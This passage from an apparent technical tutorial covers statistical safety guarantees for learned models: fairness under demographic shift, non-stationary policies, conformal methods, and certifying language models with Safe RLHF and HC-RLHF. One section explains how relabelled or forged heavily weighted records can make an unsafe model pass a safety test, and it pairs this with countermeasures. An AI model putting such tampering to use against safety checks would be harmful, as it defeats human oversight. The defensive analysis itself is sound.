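Giguere and colleagues tested Shifty on records from the 1994 US census. The classifiers predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, and the constraints compared Black and white people. The researchers simulated a drop in one sex's share of the population from 32% to 15%. They ran 25 trials for each amount of training data, with δ = 0.05.

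Shifty's failure rate after the shift stayed below 5%. Ordinary Seldonian algorithms returned fair models for the old population, but those models often broke the constraint in the new one. This comparison is the most informative about the effect of changing shares because three other methods (Fairlearn, Fairness Constraints and RFLearn) broke the disparate impact limit in every trial even before the shift. Shifty was as accurate as the ordinary Seldonian algorithms but needed slightly more data to return a model reliably.

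In a second set of experiments, Shifty knew only a range for each share, and the researchers evaluated each model on the worst mix within that range. Giguere and colleagues report that Shifty again produced consistently fair models but returned "No Solution Found" more often. The guarantee does not apply if the true share falls even slightly outside the user's range. The census range for the smaller group, 16% to 66%, would have narrowly excluded the 15% from the first experiment.

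A large shift can make the original data much less useful, as in a simulation with the Brazilian student data. One racial group grew from 0.6% of students to 30%, so each of its members received a weight of about 50. By the effective-sample-size rule, the 40,000 original records are then worth only about 2,600 from the new population. A few heavily weighted students can also dominate the mean, which makes the t-test less reliable. With these data, Shifty often returned no model for three of the five fairness measures, although the paper's introduction describes this outcome as rare in practice.

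With 25 trials, a failure rate below 5% means at most one failure. An algorithm that really failed 10% of the time would do that well in about 27% of such batches. The result held across many data sizes and constraints, which makes the evidence stronger. But the researchers built every shift to satisfy Shifty's assumption exactly, so the experiments don't test whether the assumption holds in practice.

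Two teams tried to reproduce the work in 2023. Buchner, Schutte and colleagues (2023), in *[Re] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, reran the original code with small adjustments. Their results supported the fairness guarantee, but they couldn't confirm that Shifty loses no accuracy. Shifty and the comparison methods used different classifiers and search methods, either of which could cause a difference in accuracy. Buchner and colleagues also found that some settings in the code differed from those in the original paper. The original paper is also internally inconsistent, since its stated method for choosing the census range would give about 24% to 49% for the smaller group instead of 16% to 66%.

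The second team, Agafonov, Matthijsse and colleagues (2023), added a new data set and another type of classifier in *[¬Re] A Reproducibility Case Study of "Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift"*. According to their code page, Shifty never returned an unfair model and was about 3% less accurate than the other methods. The two teams' findings on accuracy are compatible, because the original paper claims "no loss" in one place and a "minor loss" in another. But Agafonov and colleagues didn't find enough evidence that more training data keeps Shifty from returning "No Solution Found".

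### Do real populations change this way?

A plain-language summary of the Shifty paper gives the example of a model trained on data from one city and used in another. Shifty's guarantee holds in the second city only if each group has the same mix of people in both cities. If group B patients in the second city are older or see a doctor later, their harm rate could be 12% instead of 8%, and reweighting the old records would not reveal the difference.

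*Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts*, a 2024 survey, treats demographic shift as one of several kinds of change. Another is label shift, in which the proportions of the true answers change, as when more patients need admission during an epidemic. Several kinds can occur together. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarized research on two medical applications, predicting skin conditions and predicting the length of hospital stays. In both, every aspect of the data differed between environments, so methods that assume one particular kind of shift didn't apply.

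A user can make Shifty's assumption more plausible by defining narrower groups, such as combinations of age, sex and neighborhood, because more kinds of change then count as changes in group shares. However, each group then has fewer records, and a group with no records can't be reweighted.

The hospital can partly check the assumption against its own past data. If its patient mix changed over the past five years while the harm rate within each group stayed level, the assumption is more credible. A direct check needs data from the new population, and with enough of that data the hospital could run an ordinary safety test instead.

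### When the environment drifts

A policy for a sequence of decisions can also become unsafe because the environment starts to respond differently. Suppose a hospital is considering a policy of prescribing an antibiotic to which bacteria are becoming resistant. Had it used this policy over the past year, it would have cured 80% of patients in the first month and two percentage points fewer each month after that, down to 58% in the twelfth. The current policy cures 65% every month. The new policy's average over the year is 69%, so a test that ignores dates would approve it, given enough data. But next month it would probably cure only 56%.

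Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, base the safety test on a forecast. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard model of sequential decisions, and it normally assumes that the environment's rules never change.) The user chooses how many episodes, or trajectories, ahead to look. The algorithm splits the data, chooses a candidate policy and tests it as follows:

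1. For each past episode in the test data, it uses importance sampling to estimate how well the candidate would have performed at that time.
2. It fits a curve to these estimates by least squares, with the episode number as the input.
3. It extends the curve to the chosen future episode and computes a lower confidence bound on the candidate's performance there.
4. It computes an upper confidence bound for the current policy in the same way and adopts the candidate only if the candidate's lower bound is higher.

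Each bound gets half of the allowed error probability. The current policy needs a forecast too, because its performance may also be changing.

Chandak and colleagues compute the bounds with the wild bootstrap, which creates artificial data sets by randomly altering the deviations from the fitted curve, for example by flipping their signs. The bounds are therefore approximate.

The assumption that replaces an unchanging environment is that each policy's performance follows

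performance in episode i = w₁φ₁(i) + … + w_dφ_d(i) + noise.

The user chooses the functions φ₁, …, φ_d, such as a straight line for a steady trend or sine waves for seasonal changes, and the algorithm estimates the weights w. The noise must average zero and be independent from one episode to the next. If the only function is a constant, the curve is a horizontal line, which is equivalent to the usual assumption that nothing changes.

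Chandak and colleagues show that a policy's performance can change a lot between episodes even if the environment changes only slightly. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, and each counts 0.99 times as much as the one before. If the probabilities of the environment's responses change by a total of only 0.001 per episode, the policy's performance could change by as much as 9.9 per episode, on a scale from −100 to 100. After about 20 episodes, it could move from one end of the scale to the other. They also give an example in which performance changes by the maximum their formula gives, so the large figure isn't the result of a loose bound.

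A goodness-of-fit test can show whether the chosen curve describes past performance well, but not whether the trend will continue. The method assumes that performance doesn't jump suddenly, as it might when a robot is damaged or gets new sensors, and this month's records may give no sign of a jump next month.

The method also assumes that past actions don't influence how the environment changes. This may not hold for the antibiotic. If the hospital's own prescriptions cause the resistance, wider use under the new policy would speed up the decline, and the forecast from the old records would be too optimistic. Chandak, Thomas and others later studied how to evaluate policies in such cases in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-stationary Environments* (2022).

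### How far can a fairness violation grow?

A user who can't predict how the population will change may still be able to put an upper bound on the size of the change. Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, calculate how unfair a given model could become within such a bound. Their fairness measures ignore the relative sizes of the groups, so their analysis covers changes within each group, which Shifty assumes don't happen.

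One of their results covers covariate shift, in which people's features change but the relation between features and true answers doesn't. If β is the model's positive rate in a group, then

new gap in positive rates ≤ old gap + √(β₁(1 − β₁)V₁) + √(β₂(1 − β₂)V₂).

V measures how much a group has changed. Each combination of features has a ratio of new frequency to old frequency, and V is the variance of these ratios over the old population. If the frequencies typically change by about 10%, V is about 0.01. The change in a group's positive rate equals the covariance between the predictions and these ratios, which can't exceed the product of their standard deviations.

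Suppose the hospital's model admits 50% of men and 40% of women, and V is 0.01 for both. Under the formula, even this modest change could nearly double the gap, from 0.10 to 0.199. Positive rates near 50% can shift the most, because β(1 − β) is largest there.

Under label shift, the share of people whose true answer is "yes" changes, but the distribution of features among people with each true answer stays the same. The model's error rates therefore stay the same, so constraints such as equal opportunity and equalized odds still hold. Demographic parity can fail, because each group's positive rate depends on its share of "yes" answers. If the model admits 80% of patients who need admission and 10% of those who don't, a 5-point rise in the share who need it raises the positive rate by (0.80 − 0.10) · 5 = 3.5 points. If that share can shift by up to 5 points in either direction in each of two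 such groups, the gap between their positive rates could grow by up to 7 points. Chen and colleagues note that this bound is too pessimistic when both groups' rates move in the same direction, since the gap doesn't change if, for example, both rise by 3.5 points.

These formulas start from the model's true gap in the old population, which the hospital doesn't know. To get a certificate, the hospital would have to replace the true gap with a high-confidence upper bound from the safety data, then add the possible growth. Chen and colleagues also applied their bounds to US income data and showed that a classifier trained on a state's 2014 records can become less accurate and less fair on 2018 records.

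### When the model causes the shift

Deploying a model can change the population it is applied to. Chen and colleagues mention loan applicants who adjust their applications to suit a bank's model or stop applying. At the hospital, local doctors might learn that the model sends mild cases home and start referring only severe ones. The safety data can't show such reactions because the data were collected before anyone could react to the model.

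Chen and colleagues tested their label-shift bound with a simple model of such feedback, called replicator dynamics. In this model, a trait becomes more common in a group if people who have it do better than the group's average. If half of a group are qualified for a loan and qualified people do 10% better than average, 55% of the group will be qualified in the next period. The bound can be calculated from this change of 5 percentage points without knowing its cause.

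So a limit on the size of the shift is more useful here than a forecast that assumes the policy has no influence. But the user has to justify the limit for every period, and small changes can add up. Shifty's guarantee also holds if the model changes the group shares, as long as the mix of people within each group stays the same. The guarantee no longer applies if, for example, only the sickest members of group B still come to the hospital.

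### Corrupted records

The guarantee can also fail if someone tampers with the data. With 1,000 safety cases, a model passes the exact binomial test if it makes at most 38 harmful decisions. A model that makes 60 would pass if someone relabeled 22 of them as harmless. Ozisik and Thomas examined the security of these methods in *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020).

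Importance sampling can make the problem much worse. In the earlier coin-tossing example, a trajectory could have a weight of about one million. A single forged trajectory with that weight and a return of 1 would raise the average over 100,000 trajectories by about 10, even though no policy's true performance can exceed 1. Cutting off large weighted returns limits the effect of each forgery.

If the hospital assumes that at most 10 of its 1,000 safety labels are false, it can add 10 to the observed number of harmful decisions before running the test. A model then passes with at most 28 observed harms. The labels alone can't confirm this assumption, so the hospital would have to check some of them against the original medical files.

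### What to watch after deployment

Some of the assumptions that replace identical distribution become easier to check once the model is in use.

| Method | Assumption | What the user can check |
|---|---|---|
| Shifty | Only the group shares change, and they match the user's figures or ranges | The shares, almost at once; stability within groups, only with new data |
| Forecasting a policy's performance | Performance follows a smooth trend that past actions don't influence | The fit to past episodes; the forecast, only afterward |
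| Covariate-shift bound | Features change by a limited amount, and their relation to the true answers stays fixed | The features, without knowing outcomes, though this is hard when there are many; the relation, only from true answers |
| Label-shift bound | The share of true "yes" answers changes by a limited amount, and features stay the same for each answer | Only after the true answers are known |

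Group shares are the easiest to monitor, and the hospital can work out in advance which mixes its certificate covers. Suppose its safety data contain 4,000 patients from group A and 1,000 from group B, with 80 harmful decisions in each. If the hospital allocates half of δ to each group, the exact binomial upper bounds on the harm rates are about 2.5% and 9.9%. The combined bound stays within 5% if group B makes up at most about 34% of patients. The hospital can check this share every day without using more of δ, because it computed both bounds beforehand.

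To detect changes within groups, the hospital has to track outcomes. It can reverse the earlier bet, replacing the factor 1 + λ(0.05 − X) with 1 + λ(X − 0.05), so that the gambler gains from each harmful decision. If the harm rate stays at or below 5%, the gambler's wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the hospital can raise an alarm when it does.

A large deterioration triggers this alarm quickly. If the harm rate jumps to 10%, the alarm comes after about 145 patients on average with the best choice of λ. If the rate rises to 5.6%, as in the opening example, the alarm takes about 8,200 patients, and by then the model has made about 50 more harmful decisions than the limit allows. If group B's share had jumped to 60%, the same kind of bet on group shares would need about 20 patients to show that it had passed 34%.

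Monitoring outcomes doesn't require the user to foresee the cause of a problem, so it could also reveal a model that behaves differently in use than it did in testing. But it works only if the hospital learns what happens to the patients it sends home, and some harms take months or years to appear.

After an alarm, the hospital can return to its previous decision method while it collects safety data from the new population. It should check that method too. If its doctors also make more mistakes with group B, their harm rate rose when the mix changed, and the hospital can no longer tell from the old figures which option is safer.

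## How does this compare with other ways of training under constraints?

The penalty in the hiring example had a fixed weight λ, and a user with one training set had no way to find the right value. Lagrangian training adjusts the weight automatically. Other methods keep the trained model unchanged and choose a cautious cutoff for its decisions. Some of these offer guarantees similar to the Seldonian one.

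### A price on harm

For the hospital, Lagrangian training looks for a model with a low value of

L(θ, λ) = error rate of θ + λ · (harm rate of θ − 0.05).

The multiplier λ works like a price. At λ = 2, one extra percentage point of harm costs as much as two extra percentage points of error. Training alternates between improving the model at the current price and changing the price:

new λ = old λ + η · (harm rate − 0.05), but never below zero.

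With a harm limit of 5% and a step size η of 10, a harm rate of 8% raises the Lagrange multiplier by 0.3 and a harm rate of 3% lowers it by 0.2. The multiplier settles at the value where the harm rate is exactly 5%, or at zero if the most accurate model is already within the limit. Safe RLHF, a method for training language models, uses this kind of multiplier.

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) applied the idea to fairness constraints. It describes training as a game in which one player picks a classifier and the other sets a penalty for violating each constraint. These become penalties attached to the training examples, so any classification algorithm that accepts such penalties can pick the next classifier without handling fairness itself. Fairlearn, one of the comparison methods in the experiments on students' grades, includes this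 approach. According to *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a collection of information sheets on bias-reduction methods, Fairlearn's version can wrap any learning algorithm that has the usual functions for fitting and predicting.

The game produces a mixture of classifiers, and each prediction comes from one of them, drawn at random. A mixture can reach levels of harm that adjusting the penalty weight on harm can't. Suppose the hospital has only two good models, one with 8% harm and 10% error, the other with 2% harm and 16% error. Training picks the first model if the weight is below 1 and the second if it is above 1, so no weight leads to 5% harm. Using each model for a random half of the patients gives 5% harm and 13% error. But whether a patient goes home then depends partly on chance, which a hospital may find hard to defend.

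The user no longer has to guess λ, but still sets a cap on the sum of the λ values, a step size and a stopping rule.

### Why the limit can fail on new patients

Reducing harm usually lowers accuracy, so Lagrangian training tends to stop at the limit. With a 5% limit, the finished model has a harm rate of about 5% on the training data. Even without overfitting, its true rate would be above 5% about as often as below.

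Searching among many models makes this worse. A model with a true harm rate of 6% has about a 10% chance of showing a harm rate of 5% or less in 1,000 training records. If the search includes 1,000 such models, about 100 will appear to meet the limit.

Agarwal and colleagues loosen the limit slightly during training so that sampling error doesn't rule out a classifier that really meets it. This helps the algorithm find the most accurate classifier. Seldonian candidate selection instead tightens the limit to help the chosen classifier pass a later test.

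Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, say that one should expect slight violations on new data even when a constraint holds in training. They propose fitting the model on one data set and using another to set the penalties for violating the constraints, much as engineers use separate validation data to choose a model's other settings.

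This works because there are far fewer possible penalties for violating the constraints than possible models. In one version of the method, the algorithm chooses from a finite list of penalties, and the training data alone determine which model goes with each one. Suppose the list has 100 penalties and the hospital has 10,000 validation cases. Hoeffding's inequality, with δ divided by 100, gives a margin of 0.019 that covers all 100 models at once, however many weights each has, compared with 0.012 for a single model.

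Cotter and colleagues prove that how much the constraints can be violated then depends on the validation data and not on the complexity of the model class. Their proofs cover idealized algorithms, though. The simpler versions in their experiments have no guarantee, although they satisfied the constraints on new data better than training on a single data set did. The method also always returns a classifier, so a user with too little data gets no warning.

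### Guarantees that depend on the model class

Learning theory offers a guarantee without a separate test. In *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning* (2020), Chamon and Ribeiro extend the standard definition of a learnable class of models. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm must return a model that

- scores within ε of the best possible result, and
- breaks no constraint by more than ε.

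The algorithm must achieve this for every possible population once it has enough data. The amount of data it needs may depend on ε, δ and the class of models, but not on the population. Each constraint can also have its own data source, so the hospital could measure accuracy on all patients and harm on an extra sample from a small group. *Everywhere Learning* (2026) uses a similar definition for pointwise constraints, which apply to individual cases instead of averages.

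Chamon and Ribeiro show that constrained learning is no harder in this sense than ordinary learning, but ordinary learning already requires a limited class of models. For yes-or-no classifiers, the standard condition is a finite VC dimension, meaning that beyond some number of examples, the models cannot produce every possible pattern of labels. A multiplier method also benefits from some variety in the class. In the example with two models, adding a third with about 5% harm and 13% error would make the random mixture unnecessary.

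A model with a 7% harm rate satisfies the definition if the limit is 5% and ε is 0.02. The hospital could correct for this by training with a limit of 3%, if some model meets it. The guarantee would then have the Seldonian form, but it could require an enormous amount of data.

A class with a finite number K of models shows why. By Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, with probability at least 1 − δ no model's true harm rate exceeds its training rate by more than

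√( ln(K/δ) / (2N) ),

where N is the number of records. A neural network with a million weights, each stored in 32 bits, has up to 2 to the power of 32 million possible settings. Reducing the margin to 0.02 for all of them would take about 28 billion records. A safety test with Hoeffding's inequality needs about 3,700 cases for the same margin because it covers only one model. There are sharper measures of complexity than a count of models, but data requirements based on them still grow with the complexity of the class.

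### One error rate and one cutoff

The hospital can avoid this problem by training its model however it likes and using held-out data to set only a cutoff. Neyman-Pearson classification does this when one type of error matters much more than the other. It keeps the rate of the more serious error at or below a limit α (alpha) with high probability and makes the other rate as low as it can. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) gives a procedure for any classifier that produces a score, including logistic regression and random forests.

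Suppose the hospital wants to send home at most 5% of the patients who need admission. This miss rate counts only those patients, unlike the earlier harm rate, which counted all decisions. The procedure has three steps:

1. Train a model that gives each patient a score for how safe it seems to send them home.
2. Score n held-out patients who needed admission, and sort the scores from s₁ to s_n, lowest first.
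3. Choose a rank k, and send home only future patients who score above s_k.

The rank k follows from a short calculation. Let q be the score that exactly a share α of patients who need admission exceed. The true miss rate is above α only if s_k is below q, which means that at least k of the n held-out scores fall below q. Each score does so with probability 1 − α, so

Pr(miss rate > α) = Σ C(n, j) (1 − α)ʲ α^(n−j), summed over j = k, …, n.

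The procedure uses the smallest k that keeps this sum at or below δ. The most cautious choice is k = n, which puts the cutoff at the highest held-out score and leaves only the term (1 − α)ⁿ. With α = δ = 0.05, this term is 0.0510 for n = 58 and 0.0485 for n = 59, so the hospital needs at least 59 held-out patients who needed admission.

With exactly 59 patients, the cutoff can't let the model send any of them home. With 100, it can let the model send up to one home, and with 1,000, up to 38. The exact binomial safety test also allowed 38 harms in 1,000 cases, but it required a model chosen without looking at the safety data. Here the hospital uses the same patients to choose the cutoff and to justify it.

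This doesn't create a multiple comparisons problem because the cutoffs are ordered. Lowering the cutoff can only add patients to those sent home, so every cutoff below q breaks the limit and all others respect it. The procedure makes a mistake only if it goes below q.

A hospital with fewer than 59 such patients can still fall back on admitting everyone, which needs no evidence to be safe because it makes the miss rate zero.

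### When the settings aren't ordered by risk

Learn then Test, a method by Angelopoulos and colleagues, handles risks that don't rise or fall steadily with a cutoff. For example, if software deletes doubtful claims from a medical answer, a stricter cutoff might remove more true claims than false ones, which can raise the share of false claims among those that remain.

The user lists some settings for a trained model. For each setting, the method uses held-out (calibration) data to test whether the average loss exceeds the limit. It corrects for the number of tests and returns every setting that passes. With probability at least 1 − δ, all returned settings are safe, so the user can choose the most useful one. If none pass, it returns an empty list, equivalent to "No Solution Found".

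One correction is to divide δ among the settings. Another is to fix their order in advance, test each at the full δ, and stop at the first failure. The second method can approve an unsafe setting only if the first unsafe one in the order passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ.

The hospital could use this with Lagrangian training. It could train five models on its candidate data, with limits of 1% to 5%, and then test them on the safety data, starting with the most cautious. Each time a model passes, the hospital can try a more accurate one without using any more of δ. But an unlucky early failure ends the search.

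### A limit on the average

Neyman-Pearson classification and Learn then Test limit how often the calibration data lead to an unsafe choice. Conformal risk control limits the expected loss on the next case instead, averaged over both the calibration data and that case. For the hospital's cutoff, this means the lowest cutoff for which

(held-out patients sent home wrongly + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 counts the next patient as one the model gets wrong. With α = 0.05, the hospital needs 19 held-out patients instead of 59. If the cutoff is the highest of their 19 scores, the next patient who needs admission is equally likely to have any rank among the 20, so the chance that this patient scores above the cutoff is 1 in 20.

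This is correct on average, but much less reassuring for a particular hospital. If many hospitals each used their own 19 patients, about 38% of them (0.95¹⁹) would get a cutoff with a true miss rate above 5%, and 14% would get one above 10%. With 59 patients and the stricter rule, fewer than 5% of hospitals would exceed the limit.

The difference matters less with more data. With 1,000 patients, conformal risk control lets through 49 of them, compared with 38 under the high-probability rule. Under conformal risk control, about 48% of hospitals would still exceed 5%, but only about one in twenty would exceed 6.2%.

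Conformal risk control requires a loss that never increases as the setting gets more cautious. *Conformal Policy Control* drops this requirement by starting from the safest setting and stopping before the first one that fails. The limit then has an extra term, which is small if replacing one record barely changes the chosen setting and the loss changes smoothly with it.

The paper tests this version on medical answers from a language model, with the share of false claims as the loss. The method kept that share within the target at every level and retained at least as many true claims as the alternatives, often many more. Learn then Test was more conservative because it also protects against an unlucky calibration set, so part of the difference comes from its stronger guarantee.

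### Adjusting a policy until its risk is acceptable

*Conformal Policy Control* also applies the idea to whole policies. It starts with a safe policy π₀, whose expected loss is within the limit, and an optimized policy π of unknown safety. A number β (beta) determines how far the new policy may move from the safe one:

adjusted policy ∝ min(π, β · π₀),

where ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1.

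Suppose the old policy gives drug B to 10% of patients and drug A to the rest, while the optimized policy gives drug B to 80%. At β = 0.2, the adjusted policy matches the old one. Drug B's share rises to 33% at β = 1, 50% at β = 2 and 80% at β = 8. If drug A harms 2% of the patients who take it and drug B harms 9%, the optimized policy harms 7.6% of patients overall. At β = 1.5, about 43% of patients receive drug B and the overall harm rate is exactly 5%.

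The method finds β from records made under earlier policies. It starts with a small β, estimates the adjusted policy's loss by importance sampling, and adds a worst-case loss for the next action. It then raises β, stopping before this total exceeds the limit. It runs the adjusted policy by proposing actions from one of the two policies and randomly rejecting some, so it never has to retrain the optimized policy.

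The paper reports three further experiments:

- **Choosing training data:** on three data sets, the method kept the share of unacceptable records at the 20% limit while prediction error fell. In some cases the error was lower than without the limit.
- **Designing sequences:** a small language model proposed sequences in an artificial version of molecule design. Without control, over 80% of them were eventually infeasible. Limits above 60% slightly improved the best results by wasting fewer evaluations.
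- **Searching for the best point on a surface:** with a limit of 40%, the method stayed well below it, while a standard method exceeded it at each of the three settings tried.

These experiments show that the method can keep to a limit under changing policies. But the researchers constructed the constraints themselves, and a violation mostly wasted an evaluation. Results with a limit of 60% are also weak evidence of how the method would perform with a limit of 1 in 2,000. The theorem assumes exact importance weights, which require too much computation, so the experiments use approximations. Even with exact weights, the expected loss can exceed the limit by a term that depends on how much one record can change β.

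*Conformal Policy Control* argues that its method differs from Seldonian algorithms mainly because it can regulate an unsafe policy, making it safe enough to use, whereas a Seldonian algorithm can only certify its own solution and can't regulate a policy someone else trained. This is accurate for the usual safety test, but Seldonian algorithms can do more. The 2015 algorithm for policy improvement mixed a new policy with the old one, and the proof holds for any candidate. A designer could therefore take someone else's policy, choose β on the candidate data and test the adjusted policy on the safety data.

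The clearer differences are in the type of guarantee and the use of data. *Conformal Policy Control* uses the same calibration data to choose β and to support its limit, so it doesn't need another data split. The tradeoff is that it limits only the average loss.

### The methods side by side

| Method | What it limits | Over which randomness | Main assumptions | Can it refuse? | What the user sets |
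|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian training (Agarwal and colleagues) | Violation, up to an error that depends on the model class | Training data | Future cases resemble the data | No | Limit, slack, price cap, step size |
| Separate data for prices (Cotter and colleagues) | Violation, up to an error that depends on the validation data | Both data sets | As above, plus an idealized search | No | Limit, split, step size |
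| Constrained learning theory | Violation beyond ε, with high probability | Training data | Limited model class; some model meets the limit | No | Limit, ε, δ |
| Neyman-Pearson classification | One error rate, with high probability | Held-out data | Independent cases from one population | Not needed; it can always choose the safe answer | α, δ |
| Learn then Test | Average loss of every approved setting, with high probability | Calibration data | Independent cases from one population | Yes, with an empty list | α, δ, list of settings |
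| Conformal risk control | Expected loss | Calibration data and next case | Cases in random order; loss falls with caution | No; it uses the safest setting | α |
| Conformal Policy Control | Expected loss, plus a stability term | Past data and next action | Safe starting policy; known action probabilities | No; it keeps the safe policy | α, safe policy |
| Seldonian split and test | The user's g, with high probability | All the data | Safety data independent of the candidate and representative of future cases | Yes | g, δ, split |

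### Is it only a held-out test?

A skeptic could say that a Seldonian algorithm is constrained training followed by a test on held-out data. The proof supports this view because the guarantee comes entirely from that safety test, as Thomas and colleagues say of their regression algorithm in the 2017 preprint. Testing models on unused data was also standard practice long before 2017.

The definition doesn't mention a held-out test. Neyman-Pearson classification and Learn then Test satisfy the definition for the risks they handle, so they count as Seldonian even if their inventors don't use the word. The preprint also describes a penalty method that would qualify, which tunes λ from the data and adds finite-sample bounds.

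Seldonian constraints look almost the same as chance constraints, which were introduced in optimization in 1959. A chance constraint requires Pr(g(θ, W) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ, where θ is the plan and W is an uncertain future event. For example, a hospital might plan its beds so that it has enough tomorrow with 95% probability. The plan is fixed, tomorrow's arrivals are random, and the basic method requires knowing their distribution. In a Seldonian constraint, the randomness comes from the data used to choose the model, and the distribution is unknown.

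Thomas and colleagues answered part of the objection in 2019 by calling the framework their main contribution and the algorithms proofs of principle. They regard earlier policy-learning methods with guarantees as Seldonian algorithms that guard against only one kind of bad behavior, a drop in performance. They also acknowledge that data-driven robust optimization already offered high-probability guarantees, but only for convex constraints and a limited set of objectives.

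Seldonian algorithms also differ in candidate selection, which takes the later safety test into account when choosing a model. If the hospital only adds a safety test to Lagrangian training, the training stops at a harm rate of about 5%, which is right at the limit, and a model there passes the test in only about 5% of runs. With 1,000 safety cases and a near-exact test, a model needs a true harm rate of 3.2% or less to pass at least 90% of the time.

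But the hospital could also run Lagrangian training with a limit of 3.2%. The right limit depends on δ, the bound, the number of safety cases and the spread of the outcomes, and candidate selection calculates it for each model. This raises the solution rate and helps users without statistical training, though a statistician could get much of the same benefit by hand.

The user interface is a stronger reply, because the framework requires designers to let users define g. Agarwal and colleagues also support many fairness definitions, but not those that condition on the classifier's own predictions. Their method can't enforce, for example, a requirement that the same share of the model's admissions be correct in every group, because the set of admitted patients changes whenever the classifier does. A safety test can check this requirement because the model is already fixed, so its admissions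 are a subset of the safety data. The same goes for unusual constraints like the one in the tutoring example, which compared people in each state with the best result available to them. But a flexible interface doesn't make a suitable model easier to find, and someone could build the same interface for Learn then Test.

We can't tell from the published comparison with Fairlearn how much candidate selection adds, because only the Seldonian algorithms had the option of not returning a classifier. A more informative experiment would run Fairlearn with a tighter limit and the same safety test, then compare how often each method returns a model and how accurate those models are.

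## Can language models be certified this way?

A language model is a policy, because it assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. It is easier to test than an insulin policy in one respect, since researchers can run the candidate model on the safety prompts and examine its responses, without importance sampling. The constraint is harder to specify. Nobody has a formula that identifies harmful text, so researchers train a second model to score harm.

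### Two scores learned from comparisons

Developers often adjust language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns scores r that predict their choices:

Pr(people prefer response 1 to response 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

This is the Bradley–Terry model. If two scores differ by 2, people should prefer the higher-scoring response 88% of the time. Training then adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring responses, while a penalty keeps it close to the original model.

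A complete answer to a question about committing a crime is both helpful and harmful, and a single score mixes up the two. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) collected separate comparisons for each and trained a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. They wanted every response to have a cost of at most zero, but this is hard to enforce, so they limited the average cost with a Lagrange multiplier.

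The researchers trained their cost model to give unsafe responses costs above zero and safe ones costs below zero. Crowdworkers had labeled a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. In the second and third rounds of training, the researchers lowered the limit on the average cost from 0 to −3.

Human labelers judged 53.08% of responses to the evaluation prompts harmful for the starting model, Alpaca-7B, and 2.45% after three rounds of training. However, the method does not bound the probability that a trained model exceeds the cost limit on new prompts.

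### A stricter target, then a test

HC-RLHF (High-Confidence Safe RLHF), the method that Chittepu and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds this limit. The user sets δ and a threshold τ (tau) for the average cost. The constraint function is g(θ) = average cost of model θ's responses − τ. The algorithm follows the usual split-and-test procedure, with prompts as the data. It trains the language model on the candidate prompts to maximize reward, subject to

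mean cost + K · (standard deviation of cost) ≤ τ.

It then generates a response to each safety prompt, scores the responses with the cost model, and checks whether the t-test's upper bound on the average cost is at most τ.

The term with K makes the training target pessimistic. K is the sum of two t-test margins, one for the B responses in a training batch and one for the n safety prompts:

K = 4t/√B + 2t/√n.

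For δ = 0.1, t is about 1.28. Each of four processors handled 32 responses at a time, so B is 128 if it counts the responses on all four. With 4,000 safety prompts, K is about 0.50. If costs have a standard deviation of 10, training aims for a mean at least 5 below the threshold, but the safety test requires a sample mean only 0.2 below it. Nearly all of the extra margin in training comes from the small batches.

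As printed, the algorithm compares the bound on cost with zero instead of τ. This makes no difference when τ is zero, but with τ = −12 the test would approve a model whose average cost is far above the user's limit. Subtracting τ from each score before the test corrects this. The proof also requires that the safety prompts not be used to train the cost model, since the candidate learns from the cost model's scores.

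### What the experiments found

Chittepu and colleagues trained three small models (Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama3.2-3B) and compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF and with the starting models, which had learned only from example responses. An OpenAI model, identified as GPT-4 in the main text but as the smaller gpt-4o-mini in the appendix, judged the responses. The table shows the comparison with Safe RLHF on 100 new prompts.

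| Model | Judged for | HC-RLHF won | Tied | HC-RLHF lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | Helpfulness | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Harmlessness | 46% | 25% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Helpfulness | 57% | 14% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Harmlessness | 49% | 18% | 33% |

HC-RLHF did better in every row, but the evidence for its advantage on harmlessness is modest. If the two methods were equally good, gaps at least as large as those for harmlessness would occur by chance about 6% of the time for Llama and 10% for Qwen. HC-RLHF won more than 80% of the harmlessness comparisons against the starting models for both Llama and Qwen.

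To check the guarantee, the researchers ran HC-RLHF 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B with τ = 0 and δ = 0.1. Every candidate passed the safety test, and none exceeded the limit on a large held-out data set. The trials resampled a single data set, so they weren't fully independent. If they had been, the results would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 9.5%, just under the permitted 10%. The trials also didn't show whether the safety test can catch an unsafe candidate, because there were none to catch.

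In another experiment, the researchers lowered τ from 0 to −12 and trained Llama3.2-3B once at each value. HC-RLHF met the limit at all five values. Safe RLHF met it at 0, −4 and −7 but not at −9 or −12. One run per threshold can't establish a failure rate. Since HC-RLHF trains toward a much stricter target, Safe RLHF might also have passed if trained toward a lower threshold.

### What does a cost of zero mean?

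HC-RLHF leaves out the part of Safe RLHF's training that used the safe and unsafe labels, so its cost model learns only from comparisons. These depend on the differences between costs, so adding 5 to every cost would leave the predicted choices unchanged but could make a passing model fail. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) states that, in general, comparisons determine scores only up to an additive constant.

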